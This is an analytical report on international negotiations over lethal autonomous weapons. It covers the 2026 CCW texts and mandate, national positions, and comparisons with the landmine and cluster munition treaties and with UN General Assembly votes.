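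The first concerned language requiring weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. Neither word appears in the December text, which says that those responsible should be able to adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. Reliability must have been added later, because Armenia welcomed safeguards on it in the draft of 3 September. The chair's summary mentions neither word, which is consistent with the Post's report. It does include the requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects, so part of the idea of predictability survived. The loss of reliability matters more, because understanding a weapon does not prevent it from failing often.

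The December text called for "due regard for ethical considerations", and a similar passage was still in the draft at the start of the final week, but the chair's summary does not mention ethics. The United States and Russia wanted the reference removed. Israel had also asked in an open meeting to cut the sentence that combined legal and ethical assessment, according to the United Nations transcript. The reference would not have required any army to do anything specific, but it gave some standing to objections that go beyond the law, such as the argument about human dignity.

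The Post also reported that the drafters removed a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier drafts. If people had to review every target, hardly any weapon that fits paragraph 25 could operate as designed, and Singapore and Israel had objected to much weaker language. The nearest clause in the December text calls for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly concerning the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. If the Post meant a later version of this clause, the drafters removed a legal assessment of the weapon's use rather than a right to approve each strike. The general requirement of control and human judgement remained.

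The United States had given a general reason for wanting changes but had not explained these particular ones. On 3 September its delegate said that the draft was a good enough basis for further work and that the main remaining task was the "technical exercise" of stating the law accurately. "Predictable" and "reliable" are not terms from the main treaties on the conduct of war, so a lawyer could reasonably object to presenting them as law. But the drafters could have met that objection by presenting them as recommendations instead. According to the ifeng.com summary, several provisions of the Pentagon's own directive resemble the deleted ones, which suggests that the United States objected less to the standards than to accepting them internationally.

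Switzerland, Brazil and Belgium had opposed any further weakening of the draft of 3 September. Switzerland called it the minimum for moving forward and said that more deletions could put the whole package in jeopardy, while Brazil said any further dilution would be "untenable". All three still joined the consensus on a weaker text the next night. They probably judged that this was better than no report, since any party could have blocked it and the group had failed to agree on a substantive report in 2021.

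### Consent with reservations

Turkey's statement shows that a government could join the consensus while conceding very little. Turkey said that the text creates no legal obligations and that "must" only reflects obligations a state already has. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it refused to acknowledge that the passages using "must" describe customary law, which binds all states. On this reading, the paragraph on legal reviews requires nothing new of Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, or of any other state outside the Protocol, such as the United States, Israel or India.

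Turkey also said that references to control and human judgement set no new standard and do not require constant direct control. In its view, the limit on weapons that modify their own missions still allows autonomous functions, including those for navigation and self-protection, within bounds that a person has authorised. It added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. That position would rule out some of the better ways of checking what a weapon can do.

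Austria joined with the opposite complaint. At the preparatory meeting a week later, it said the outcome was well below its expectations because "a few delegations" had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, to a text developed over three years. It still considered the shared understanding a solid basis. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly found that the report did not fully reflect the progress in the talks but was sufficient to start negotiations.

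The group recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse the set and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted the set to become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Turkey agreed to the set but insisted that the group's work should not even be a step towards a binding agreement.

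## The November 2026 Review Conference and where states stand

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow the elements agreed in September. Most of them wanted to negotiate a binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Before dawn on the last day, they agreed instead that the Group of Governmental Experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They left open whether it will be binding. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the United States also opposed binding rules.

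### The proposals

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest route, which was to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and have a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. They thought negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements during the talks, and that another round of discussion would only repeat the last one, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No agreement to open talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons; drafting continues to 2028").

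Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, released a slower plan on 23 October. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that it also aimed for a binding protocol but gave negotiators two years. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which advocates for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but he quotes the drafts in detail.

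The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding document. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that governments could apply such a document without waiting for ratifications and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

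| | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

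The decision combines Schialer's deadline with the number of days the United States proposed. The group will therefore meet for 20 days in all, fewer than under any of the three proposals and fewer than the 30 it had for the September text.

Britain, France and Germany took different positions in between. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, says that France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. A hybrid might, for example, have made a ban on indiscriminate weapons compulsory and testing standards voluntary. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the countries resisting binding rules.

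### The dispute over observers

The parties first had to adopt an agenda, which Russia blocked. The dispute was mainly about the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia wanted all observers to speak in a single slot at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". Under this proposal, the whole slot would end if any party complained of a breach.

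Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members objected that one delegation could then override the conference president. The United States and Britain also criticised the conditions, so states divided differently on this issue than on a treaty.

Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties then met informally, without the EU and other observers. They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention and its protocols are working, as a Review Conference usually does.

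It is unclear whether Russia intended to delay the debate on LAWS. It had made the same demands a few days earlier at two CCW meetings on mines and unexploded munitions, which suggests that it sincerely wanted to restrict the EU. But Russia also wanted no negotiations, so the delay served its interests.

The convention was already functioning poorly. In 2025 the parties struggled to find a country willing to chair their annual meeting, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). Reaching Critical Will recorded that the meeting lasted 31 minutes.

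### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then weakened. By Thursday evening, delegations had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon, a new draft used the term "framework protocol", which hardly anyone seemed able to explain.

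During the night, the treaty's supporters gave up the protocol in stages, settling first for an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" and then for one "containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the drafters had removed both. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

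Under the adopted mandate, the expert group is to set out how international humanitarian law applies to LAWS and which measures would help states comply. It will also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. Its report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a "binding protocol".

The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will report on progress to the parties' annual meeting on 10–12 November 2027, and the group will submit its own report to the 2028 meeting. The parties also endorsed the September elements and agreed to add one full-time post to the small office that supports the convention.

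The mandate to "elaborate" a text only requires the group to work it out in detail. A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed the parties to aim for a treaty, even if they later failed to agree on one. Delegations can help draft the text while still disagreeing about whether it will be binding, and a government that wants voluntary guidelines can take part without conceding anything.

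The verb "elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty, however. In 2019, on a Russian initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty five years later. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, whereas the LAWS mandate refers only to an instrument. Supporters of a LAWS treaty therefore made their largest concession when they gave up the word "protocol", before Russia objected to "negotiate".

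In 2021 the parties used the same verb when they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" on LAWS, according to the 2022 report of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts. Two years of work under that mandate produced no treaty or draft treaty.

The mandate no longer includes the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", so it does not require the two-tier approach that the Red Cross and many governments want. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, told AFP that he still expects the group to discuss which weapons the law forbids and which weapons states can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

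### How one country can block a decision

The CCW needs consensus even to set its agenda, while many international bodies can settle disputes by majority vote, at least on procedure. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement".

This rule favours whichever government is most willing to accept no agreement. The expert group's mandate was about to expire, so the talks on LAWS might have ended if the parties had decided nothing. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving without an agreement.

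Russia also had a reason to avoid a complete failure, which might have led the treaty's supporters to take the subject to another forum. Its delegate said in September that the CCW was the best place for the subject and that moving it elsewhere would be "counterproductive". This may be why Russia accepted any new mandate at all.

The consensus rule will apply at least twice more. The expert group must agree on its report, including the recommendation about a protocol, and the parties must then agree to adopt one. Panama suggested in September that the parties look at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority call a conference on a proposed new protocol. But the article doesn't let that conference adopt a protocol by majority vote, so a single state could probably still block the final text.

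### What the counts of supporters measure

Campaigners and reporters have given very different numbers for the states on the treaty's side, mostly because they were counting answers to different questions.

| States | When | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | November 2025 | Negotiating an instrument on the basis of the existing draft |
| More than 70, of which 66 were CCW parties | August 2026 | Negotiating an instrument on the basis of the existing draft |
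| 163 | October 2026 | A UN General Assembly committee's call for negotiations on an instrument |
| 98 | Middle of the Review Conference | A legally binding instrument |
| About a dozen | Review Conference | A protocol within one year |

The first two counts, both from Stop Killer Robots, did not measure support for a binding treaty, since an "instrument" can be binding or not. A working paper published by the United Nations (2025) names 44 of the states in the first group, including France and Germany. Both countries could therefore later back something softer than a protocol without contradicting themselves. The total rose above 70 in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined together, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The August figure comes from Stop Killer Robots (2026).

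The 66 parties in that count were just over half of the CCW's 128. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the figure of 98, which is close to the "around 100" that Reuters reported in Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). If all 98 states were CCW parties, they would be 77 per cent of the total, but some may not be. The committee vote was open to every UN member, and the resolution called for "negotiations on an instrument" without requiring the instrument to be binding.

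A clear majority of the CCW's members therefore probably wants a binding agreement. The counts don't show how many of these governments would ratify one, or whether they agree on what it should ban. In a working paper for the conference, the ICRC noted that the expert group had been unable to agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions. The counts also give Austria the same weight as the United States. That is fair for measuring opinion, but it makes the counts a poor guide to how many autonomous weapons a treaty would cover.

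### What governments want, and why

Many of the positions below come from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-generated transcript of the September preparatory meeting.

| State | Position | Main reason it gives | What it builds or buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | Easier to update and quicker to apply than a treaty | The Hornet drone; roughly $54 billion requested for its autonomous warfare group |
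| Russia | More discussion and no new limits | Existing law applies in full, and LAWS can reduce harm | The V2U, an apparently fully autonomous drone |
| China | Rules agreed by consensus, with a ban only on a narrow class of weapon | Rules must be acceptable to all parties | The ASN-301, which resembles the radar-hunting Harpy |
| India | Further deliberation, with no parallel treaty elsewhere | Security needs differ, and rules should not stigmatise technology | Harpys from Israel |
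| Israel | No binding rules | Existing law does not require human control as such | The Harpy, which it also exports |
| Turkey | No step towards a binding agreement | States already have the obligations they need | The Kargu-2, which it also exports |
| Ukraine | Not among the 44 states named in 2025 | Its military wants autonomy to spare soldiers and overcome jamming | Drones that may select launchers and radars themselves |
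| Britain | A mandate that keeps the September consensus | Progress needs broad support and military expertise | Phalanx guns on its warships |
| France | A partly binding text | Experts still have to work out reviews, testing and accountability | Its own loitering munitions |
| Germany | An "international instrument" | Consensus requires concessions from all sides | Home of Helsing, which makes the HX-2 strike drone |
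| Austria | A binding protocol | National interpretations would otherwise diverge | Surveillance drones; not a leading maker of autonomous weapons |
| Brazil | A binding protocol | The matter is urgent, and the September text lacks reliability and predictability | Military aircraft; not a leading maker of autonomous weapons |
| Mexico | Negotiated bans and restrictions | Protecting victims comes first, and discussion has done its work | Not a leading maker of autonomous weapons |
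| Pakistan | A binding instrument | New weapons need safeguards that older law doesn't spell out | Armed drones from China and Turkey |

American objections to a treaty have changed little in substance. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that officials feared a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it. The concern about uneven compliance is serious because cheating would be hard to detect. But it also applies to voluntary guidelines, which a government could ignore without breaking the law. The argument that rules would need updating applies more to test procedures than to a simple ban. A ban on weapons that target people, for example, would not need revising whenever recognition software improved.

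The United States has also resisted the idea of human control itself. In March 2026 its delegation proposed replacing the term with "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella. It accepted "control and human judgement" in September, after the drafters had moved the word "human" to come before "judgement".

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. It also says LAWS can significantly reduce the harm done in war. That is possible in principle, but Russia's V2U has reportedly caused civilian casualties.

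China's position is easy to mistake for support for a broad ban. In 2018 it said it was willing to negotiate a short protocol against using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not against developing them. Its definition of an unacceptable weapon, set out that year and repeated in 2022, has five parts:

- it is lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point during the task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
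- it kills regardless of the conditions or the target
- it learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expect

If a weapon must have all five features to meet the definition, almost nothing an army would want to buy does. A drone that has an abort command or whose software stays fixed after training falls outside it. So do the Harpy and the ASN-301, because they attack only radars and the definition covers only weapons that kill regardless of the target. A weapon that did so would already be illegal because it is indiscriminate. China could therefore support a ban on weapons that meet this definition without giving up any weapon it is known to have.

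India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore argue that rules should include the countries that can build these weapons. Singapore's delegate said in September that a binding treaty without them would "hardly be considered effective". This is a good reason to keep the major powers in the talks while they might still agree to something, but a weaker one if they have decided against any binding rule, because waiting for them would then mean having no binding rule.

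Ukraine has said little publicly about the talks, but its caution is understandable. If it accepted a new limit, it would be giving up weapons during a war with Russia, which has rejected any new limit.

Some governments support a treaty even though they may have something to lose by it. Stop Killer Robots points out that the 46 states of 2025 included some that had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, and France and Germany have substantial arms industries. Austria says it fears that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the application of international law, a concern that doesn't depend on what weapons it makes. Having nothing to lose explains Mexico's support fairly well, and Pakistan may also hope to restrain India, a richer rival.

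Pakistan submitted elements of a legal instrument to the expert group in 2024 (listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). When other delegations objected in March 2026 that existing law does not mention human control, Pakistan answered that the test should be whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century. With that answer, Pakistan makes a case for new law but also concedes that human control might be new law, which the ICRC and several treaty supporters deny.

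### Progress or delay?

Thöni called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The best evidence for this view is that the group must now draft the instrument itself and say whether it should be binding, whereas the 2023 mandate asked only for elements that an instrument might contain. The United States had wanted the final report in 2031 but accepted 2028.

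The change is smaller than it looks, because in 2024 the U.S. government already described the earlier mandate as pointing towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument". The United States can accept that goal as long as the instrument is voluntary.

The ICRC (2026), which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted that the parties had not agreed to a "clear and immediate" negotiating mandate. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years", ABC News reported. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that any mandate without a specified outcome would waste resources and that states should reject it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, thought the outcome could be seen as either positive or negative.

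The critics' best argument is that the mandate does nothing to change the positions of Russia and the United States, either of which can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. Under its previous mandate, the group was supposed to finish preferably before the end of 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, but it finished in September 2026. Drone software can change within weeks, so armies may have fielded several more generations of it by the time the group reports.

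The decision looks more like a delay than a step towards a binding treaty. It could still lead to a more detailed common text, since even the United States proposed one. In September, France and the United States both said the legal review of modified weapons needed more work. Even a voluntary agreed rule on when a software update requires a new review would be useful, because an update can be enough to make a drone autonomous.

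## The landmine precedent and a treaty made outside the Geneva talks

States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons could write a treaty among themselves, without Russia or the United States. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, both times after the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had failed to agree on a ban. The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, could also vote to open negotiations. Either way, the treaty would bind only the countries that joined. The landmine ban achieved a good deal despite this limit, but five European countries have left it because they fear Russia.

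### How the landmine ban came about

The CCW's original protocol on mines, from 1980, limited how armies could use them. By the mid-1990s, a common estimate was that mines killed or injured 26,000 people a year. The CCW's parties met in Vienna in 1995 to tighten the rules but failed to agree. They met again twice, and in May 1996 adopted a revised protocol that fell well short of a ban. Anti-personnel mines had to be detectable, and those outside marked and guarded minefields had to disable themselves after a time. Countries that needed longer could put off complying with some of these rules for nine years.

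That October, Canada held a meeting in Ottawa for governments that wanted to go further, and 50 took part. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them back to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. Austrian diplomats wrote the first draft, and delegations finished the text in Oslo in September 1997.

Governments had to accept the aim of a total ban before they could participate fully in Oslo, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States attended and asked for an exception for mines in Korea and the option of a nine-year delay, among other changes. The other governments refused, and the United States stayed out of the treaty. In the CCW, it could have blocked the text until it got those changes.

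In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It took effect on 1 March 1999 and prohibits using, producing, stockpiling or transferring the mines, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), a research project that serves the campaigns against both weapons. Members must also destroy their stocks, clear mined land and help victims. On 1 December 2025 the treaty had 166 members. The 31 countries outside it included China, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, the United States and both Koreas.

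### What the ban changed

The treaty's effect is clearest in production. More than 50 countries had made anti-personnel mines before the treaty. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists only 12 that still develop, produce or acquire them, all outside the treaty. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. The treaty did not cause all of this change, since the United States, which is not among the 12, had already stopped exporting mines in 1992.

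The treaty has been less successful at ending the use of mines. Russia and Myanmar, which have not joined it, have used them extensively, according to The Financial Express' *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025). Armed groups laid them in ten member countries, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria. In 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, also a member, of laying mines along their border, which Cambodia denies.

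Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose again. Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) gives 6,279 for 2024, 90 per cent of them civilians. Nine of the 40 countries covered in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) had more than 100 casualties each.

These totals are a poor measure of the treaty's own effect, because they include victims of unexploded shells and improvised mines, and because they rise and fall with wars. Mine clearance, which the treaty requires, has surely prevented many deaths. But the end of long wars in countries such as Angola would have reduced casualties anyway, and fighting in Syria and Myanmar has since increased them.

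### Cluster munitions and blinding lasers

A cluster munition scatters small explosives over an area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In November 2006, months after Israel had used large numbers of them in Lebanon, the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, where 46 committed to a treaty in February 2007. Britain had argued that it needed some of its remaining cluster munitions, but it gave them up during the final round of talks. Britain, France and Germany all joined the treaty.

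The convention had some influence on countries outside it. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. But in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine old stocks of them, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention.

In October 1995, at the same Vienna meeting that failed on landmines, the parties to the CCW agreed on its one successful preventive ban, which covers lasers designed to blind people permanently. The major powers could join because they gave up very little. A Chinese company had offered such a weapon for sale that year and the United States had been developing others, but no army depended on them. The protocol also let armies keep rangefinders and other useful lasers, even though these could blind people by accident.

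| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where states agreed the ban | Outside the CCW | Outside the CCW | In the CCW, by consensus |
| Governments at the start | 50 in October 1996 | 46 in February 2007 | All CCW parties |
| Signatures on opening | 122 in December 1997 | 94 in December 2008 | None needed; adopted October 1995 |
| United States, Russia and China | All outside | All outside | All members |
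| Armies' use before the ban | Widespread | Widespread | None known |

For autonomous weapons, the nearest equivalent to the laser protocol would be a ban based on China's five-part definition, which covers almost nothing an army would want. Every major power could probably accept such a ban. A ban that covered Russia's V2U drone, or munitions that search an area for vehicles, would require them to give up weapons they already use or plan to buy.

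The two earlier treaties also had different effects on the CCW. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States rejected the full ban on mines, but all belong to the CCW's revised mine protocol of 1996, so they are still bound by weaker rules. The United States and others later sought a similar arrangement for cluster munitions, but about 50 countries opposed their draft in 2011 because it would have given new legal cover to weapons that most of those countries had just banned. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW would have to decide whether to accept a weaker CCW text alongside it.

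### Why five countries left the Mine Ban Treaty

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty banning landmines, citing growing military threats from Russia. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, and the last of the five notice periods ended in February 2026. All five countries border Russia, which has never been bound by the treaty. Russian mines have caused thousands of casualties in Ukraine since February 2022 and contaminated vast areas of land, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025).

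Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a country at war remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it would suspend its obligations instead. Human Rights Watch calls this unlawful because the treaty's prohibitions also apply during armed conflict. Several other countries in the treaty have objected. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor reports growing signs that Ukraine used anti-personnel mines in 2024 and 2025, though the scale is unclear.

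Only five of the treaty's 166 members left, but the ban had put those five at a real military disadvantage. Finland and Poland had not joined until 2012, when an attack by Russia seemed much less likely. Most of the remaining members do not expect a land invasion, so their staying shows less about whether countries would keep to the treaty if they felt threatened.

The same governments would be hard to recruit for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Ukraine is unlikely to join one while it is fighting Russia. Drafters could make withdrawal slower or forbid it in wartime, but the mine treaty already restricts withdrawal in wartime, and that did not stop Ukraine. A stricter clause might also discourage countries at risk of attack from joining.

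### How far the analogy goes

Mines are simple autonomous weapons, so the Mine Ban Treaty already forbids one class of autonomous weapons that target people. Whether it permits a device can depend on how the device is triggered. A member's army may keep the Claymore, an American mine that fires steel balls in one direction, if a soldier sets it off by hand. The army may not attach a tripwire to it. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, and this exclusion made the treaty easier for many armies to accept.

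A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people would follow this model closely, because it would not cover munitions that search for tanks. The full Red Cross proposal would restrict those munitions too.

But unlike a tripwire, the software setting that lets a drone choose its own target is not visible. Mines also remain in the ground, where journalists can photograph them and clearance teams count them. The Mine Ban Treaty has managed without an inspectorate partly because campaigners can gather this kind of evidence. Drones leave much less of it, as the Libyan case showed.

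Once a country has cleared its minefields and destroyed its stocks of mines, its farmers are safer, whether or not Russia has signed the mine ban treaty. A treaty banning autonomous drones would protect a country's citizens from their own police and army, if it covered both, but would do little to protect them from an invader that had not signed.

Military value is another difference between landmines and autonomous weapons, though the evidence is less clear-cut than it seems. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts that found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome, and dozens of military officers endorsed its conclusions. Autonomy clearly matters in Ukraine, but the best figures on its benefits concern drones that follow a target a person has marked, which hardly any proposed treaty would restrict. There is less evidence on the value of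 weapons that find their own targets, and almost no public evidence on those that target people.

The low price of these weapons makes a treaty more urgent and harder to enforce. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's ambassador in Geneva, expects companies to sell autonomous weapons at relatively low prices and thinks they will spread easily. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, described the risk of them spreading to armed groups as perhaps unprecedented. The landmine treaty made it harder for such groups to buy factory-made mines, though many learned to make their own. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably have less effect on supply, because no government would ban the commercial parts that go into them.

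The landmine analogy is therefore fairly good for autonomous weapons that target people but poor for those that target vehicles or radars. Even for weapons that target people, unusually low tension between the major powers helped governments negotiate the 1997 treaty, whereas states are now considering limits on autonomous weapons while two armies at war compete to improve them.

### The General Assembly votes

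The General Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every UN member has a vote, has backed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Austria introduced the first three with groups of other countries, after 70 states made a joint statement in 2022.

| Year | Resolution | Committee vote | What the Assembly or its committee asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | A report by the secretary-general on governments' views |
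| 2024 | 79/62 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | Completion of the Geneva elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | Committee text | 163 for | Negotiations on an instrument |

Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia opposed the first resolution in committee, while China, Israel and Turkey were among those that abstained, according to Computer Weekly. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the second. The United States joined Russia in opposing the third, in 2025. The full Assembly confirmed all three texts, with 152 votes in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The 2025 vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

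Support has hardly grown. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the committee total in October 2026 was one vote below that of 2023. But the resolutions have become more ambitious, moving from collecting opinions to calling for negotiations, and very few governments have stopped supporting them. None of the resolutions required a government to give up a weapon or promise to join a treaty, so voting for them committed a government to little.

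The New York consultations in May 2025 were the first UN talks on the subject open to every member state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Kmentt said they helped the chair of the Geneva expert group consider a wider range of views. He also argued that the Geneva talks concentrate on the law of armed conflict and neglect proliferation, human rights, criminal law and the risk of escalation. Many countries that could face these weapons, particularly in Southeast Asia, do not belong to the CCW.

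The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), resolution 80/57, reflects this wider agenda. The Assembly affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons and expressed concern about an arms race and about weapons reaching armed groups. It also recognised that new technologies might help protect civilians in some circumstances, an argument that the United States and Russia make against new limits. The Assembly sent the work back to the CCW rather than create a rival negotiation.

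### What the Assembly could do by majority

The Assembly decides important questions by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, and others by a simple majority. The 163 supporters in October make up 84 per cent of the UN's 193 members, so the Assembly could easily vote to open treaty negotiations if most of those supporters agreed. It could also let the negotiators decide by vote, which would remove the power to block decisions that Russia and the United States have in Geneva.

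The UN General Assembly has done something similar twice. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. In 2016 the Assembly called a conference to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted the treaty the following year. Kmentt was one of its architects.

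The Assembly's resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, and a treaty it adopts by vote binds only the states that ratify it. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty banning them. The arms trade treaty did somewhat better. China abstained from the 2013 vote but joined in 2020, though Russia never signed and the United States signed but did not ratify.

A ban could in theory become customary law, which also binds countries outside the treaty. That would require states to follow the ban widely, and to do so because they believed the law required it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to find a customary ban in the General Assembly's resolutions against nuclear weapons, partly because many countries had voted against them or abstained. Far fewer countries have opposed the resolutions on autonomous weapons, but these do not yet state a ban, and several of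 the opponents build the weapons.

The CCW has its own majority procedure, the Article 8 conference that Panama raised in September. At least 65 parties would have to agree to call one, and Stop Killer Robots points out that states outside the CCW could also attend. By August 2026, 66 parties were ready to negotiate on the Geneva text, just enough to call a conference, but not all of them had agreed to use this procedure. A conference would probably leave the veto over the final text in place, so it would be more useful for starting negotiations than for finishing them.

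### What would make supporters leave the CCW

Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, expects the prospects for a treaty outside the Geneva talks to depend on the talks planned for 2027 and 2028. According to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), he thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to pursue them elsewhere. He says a new process like the one on cluster munitions would require the CCW to fail to produce meaningful results and the majority to have the political will to act. The first condition seems more likely to be met than the second, because the same majority accepted a weak mandate in November rather than leave with nothing.

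Stop Killer Robots is less patient. Before the November conference it argued that starting negotiations mattered more than where they were held, that one year was enough for them, and that countries that value international law should go ahead even if others refuse. It counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty, more than signed the landmine ban in 1997, though expressing support is much easier than joining.

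A better comparison is with the groups that began the earlier processes. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the Geneva text in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later. That is more than Canada or Norway started with. However, the 42 had offered to negotiate within the CCW, whereas the governments that met in Oslo in 2007 had committed to a ban whether or not the CCW agreed.

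A new process would also need a government to lead it. Austria is an obvious candidate, and the sponsors of its first resolution included Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, so it would not have to rely on Europeans. But in April 2026 Kmentt still hoped to use the Geneva text for negotiations and wanted to address the concerns of the few hesitant countries. He said one forum was not enough, which supports working in several at once but not necessarily leaving the CCW.

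Russia's objection to moving the talks is partly self-interested, because it would lose its veto. Singapore's objection is harder to dismiss: a treaty needs to include the countries able to build these weapons to be effective. Most of the best-documented weapons that choose their own targets come from countries that would probably stay outside the treaty, such as Russia and Israel.

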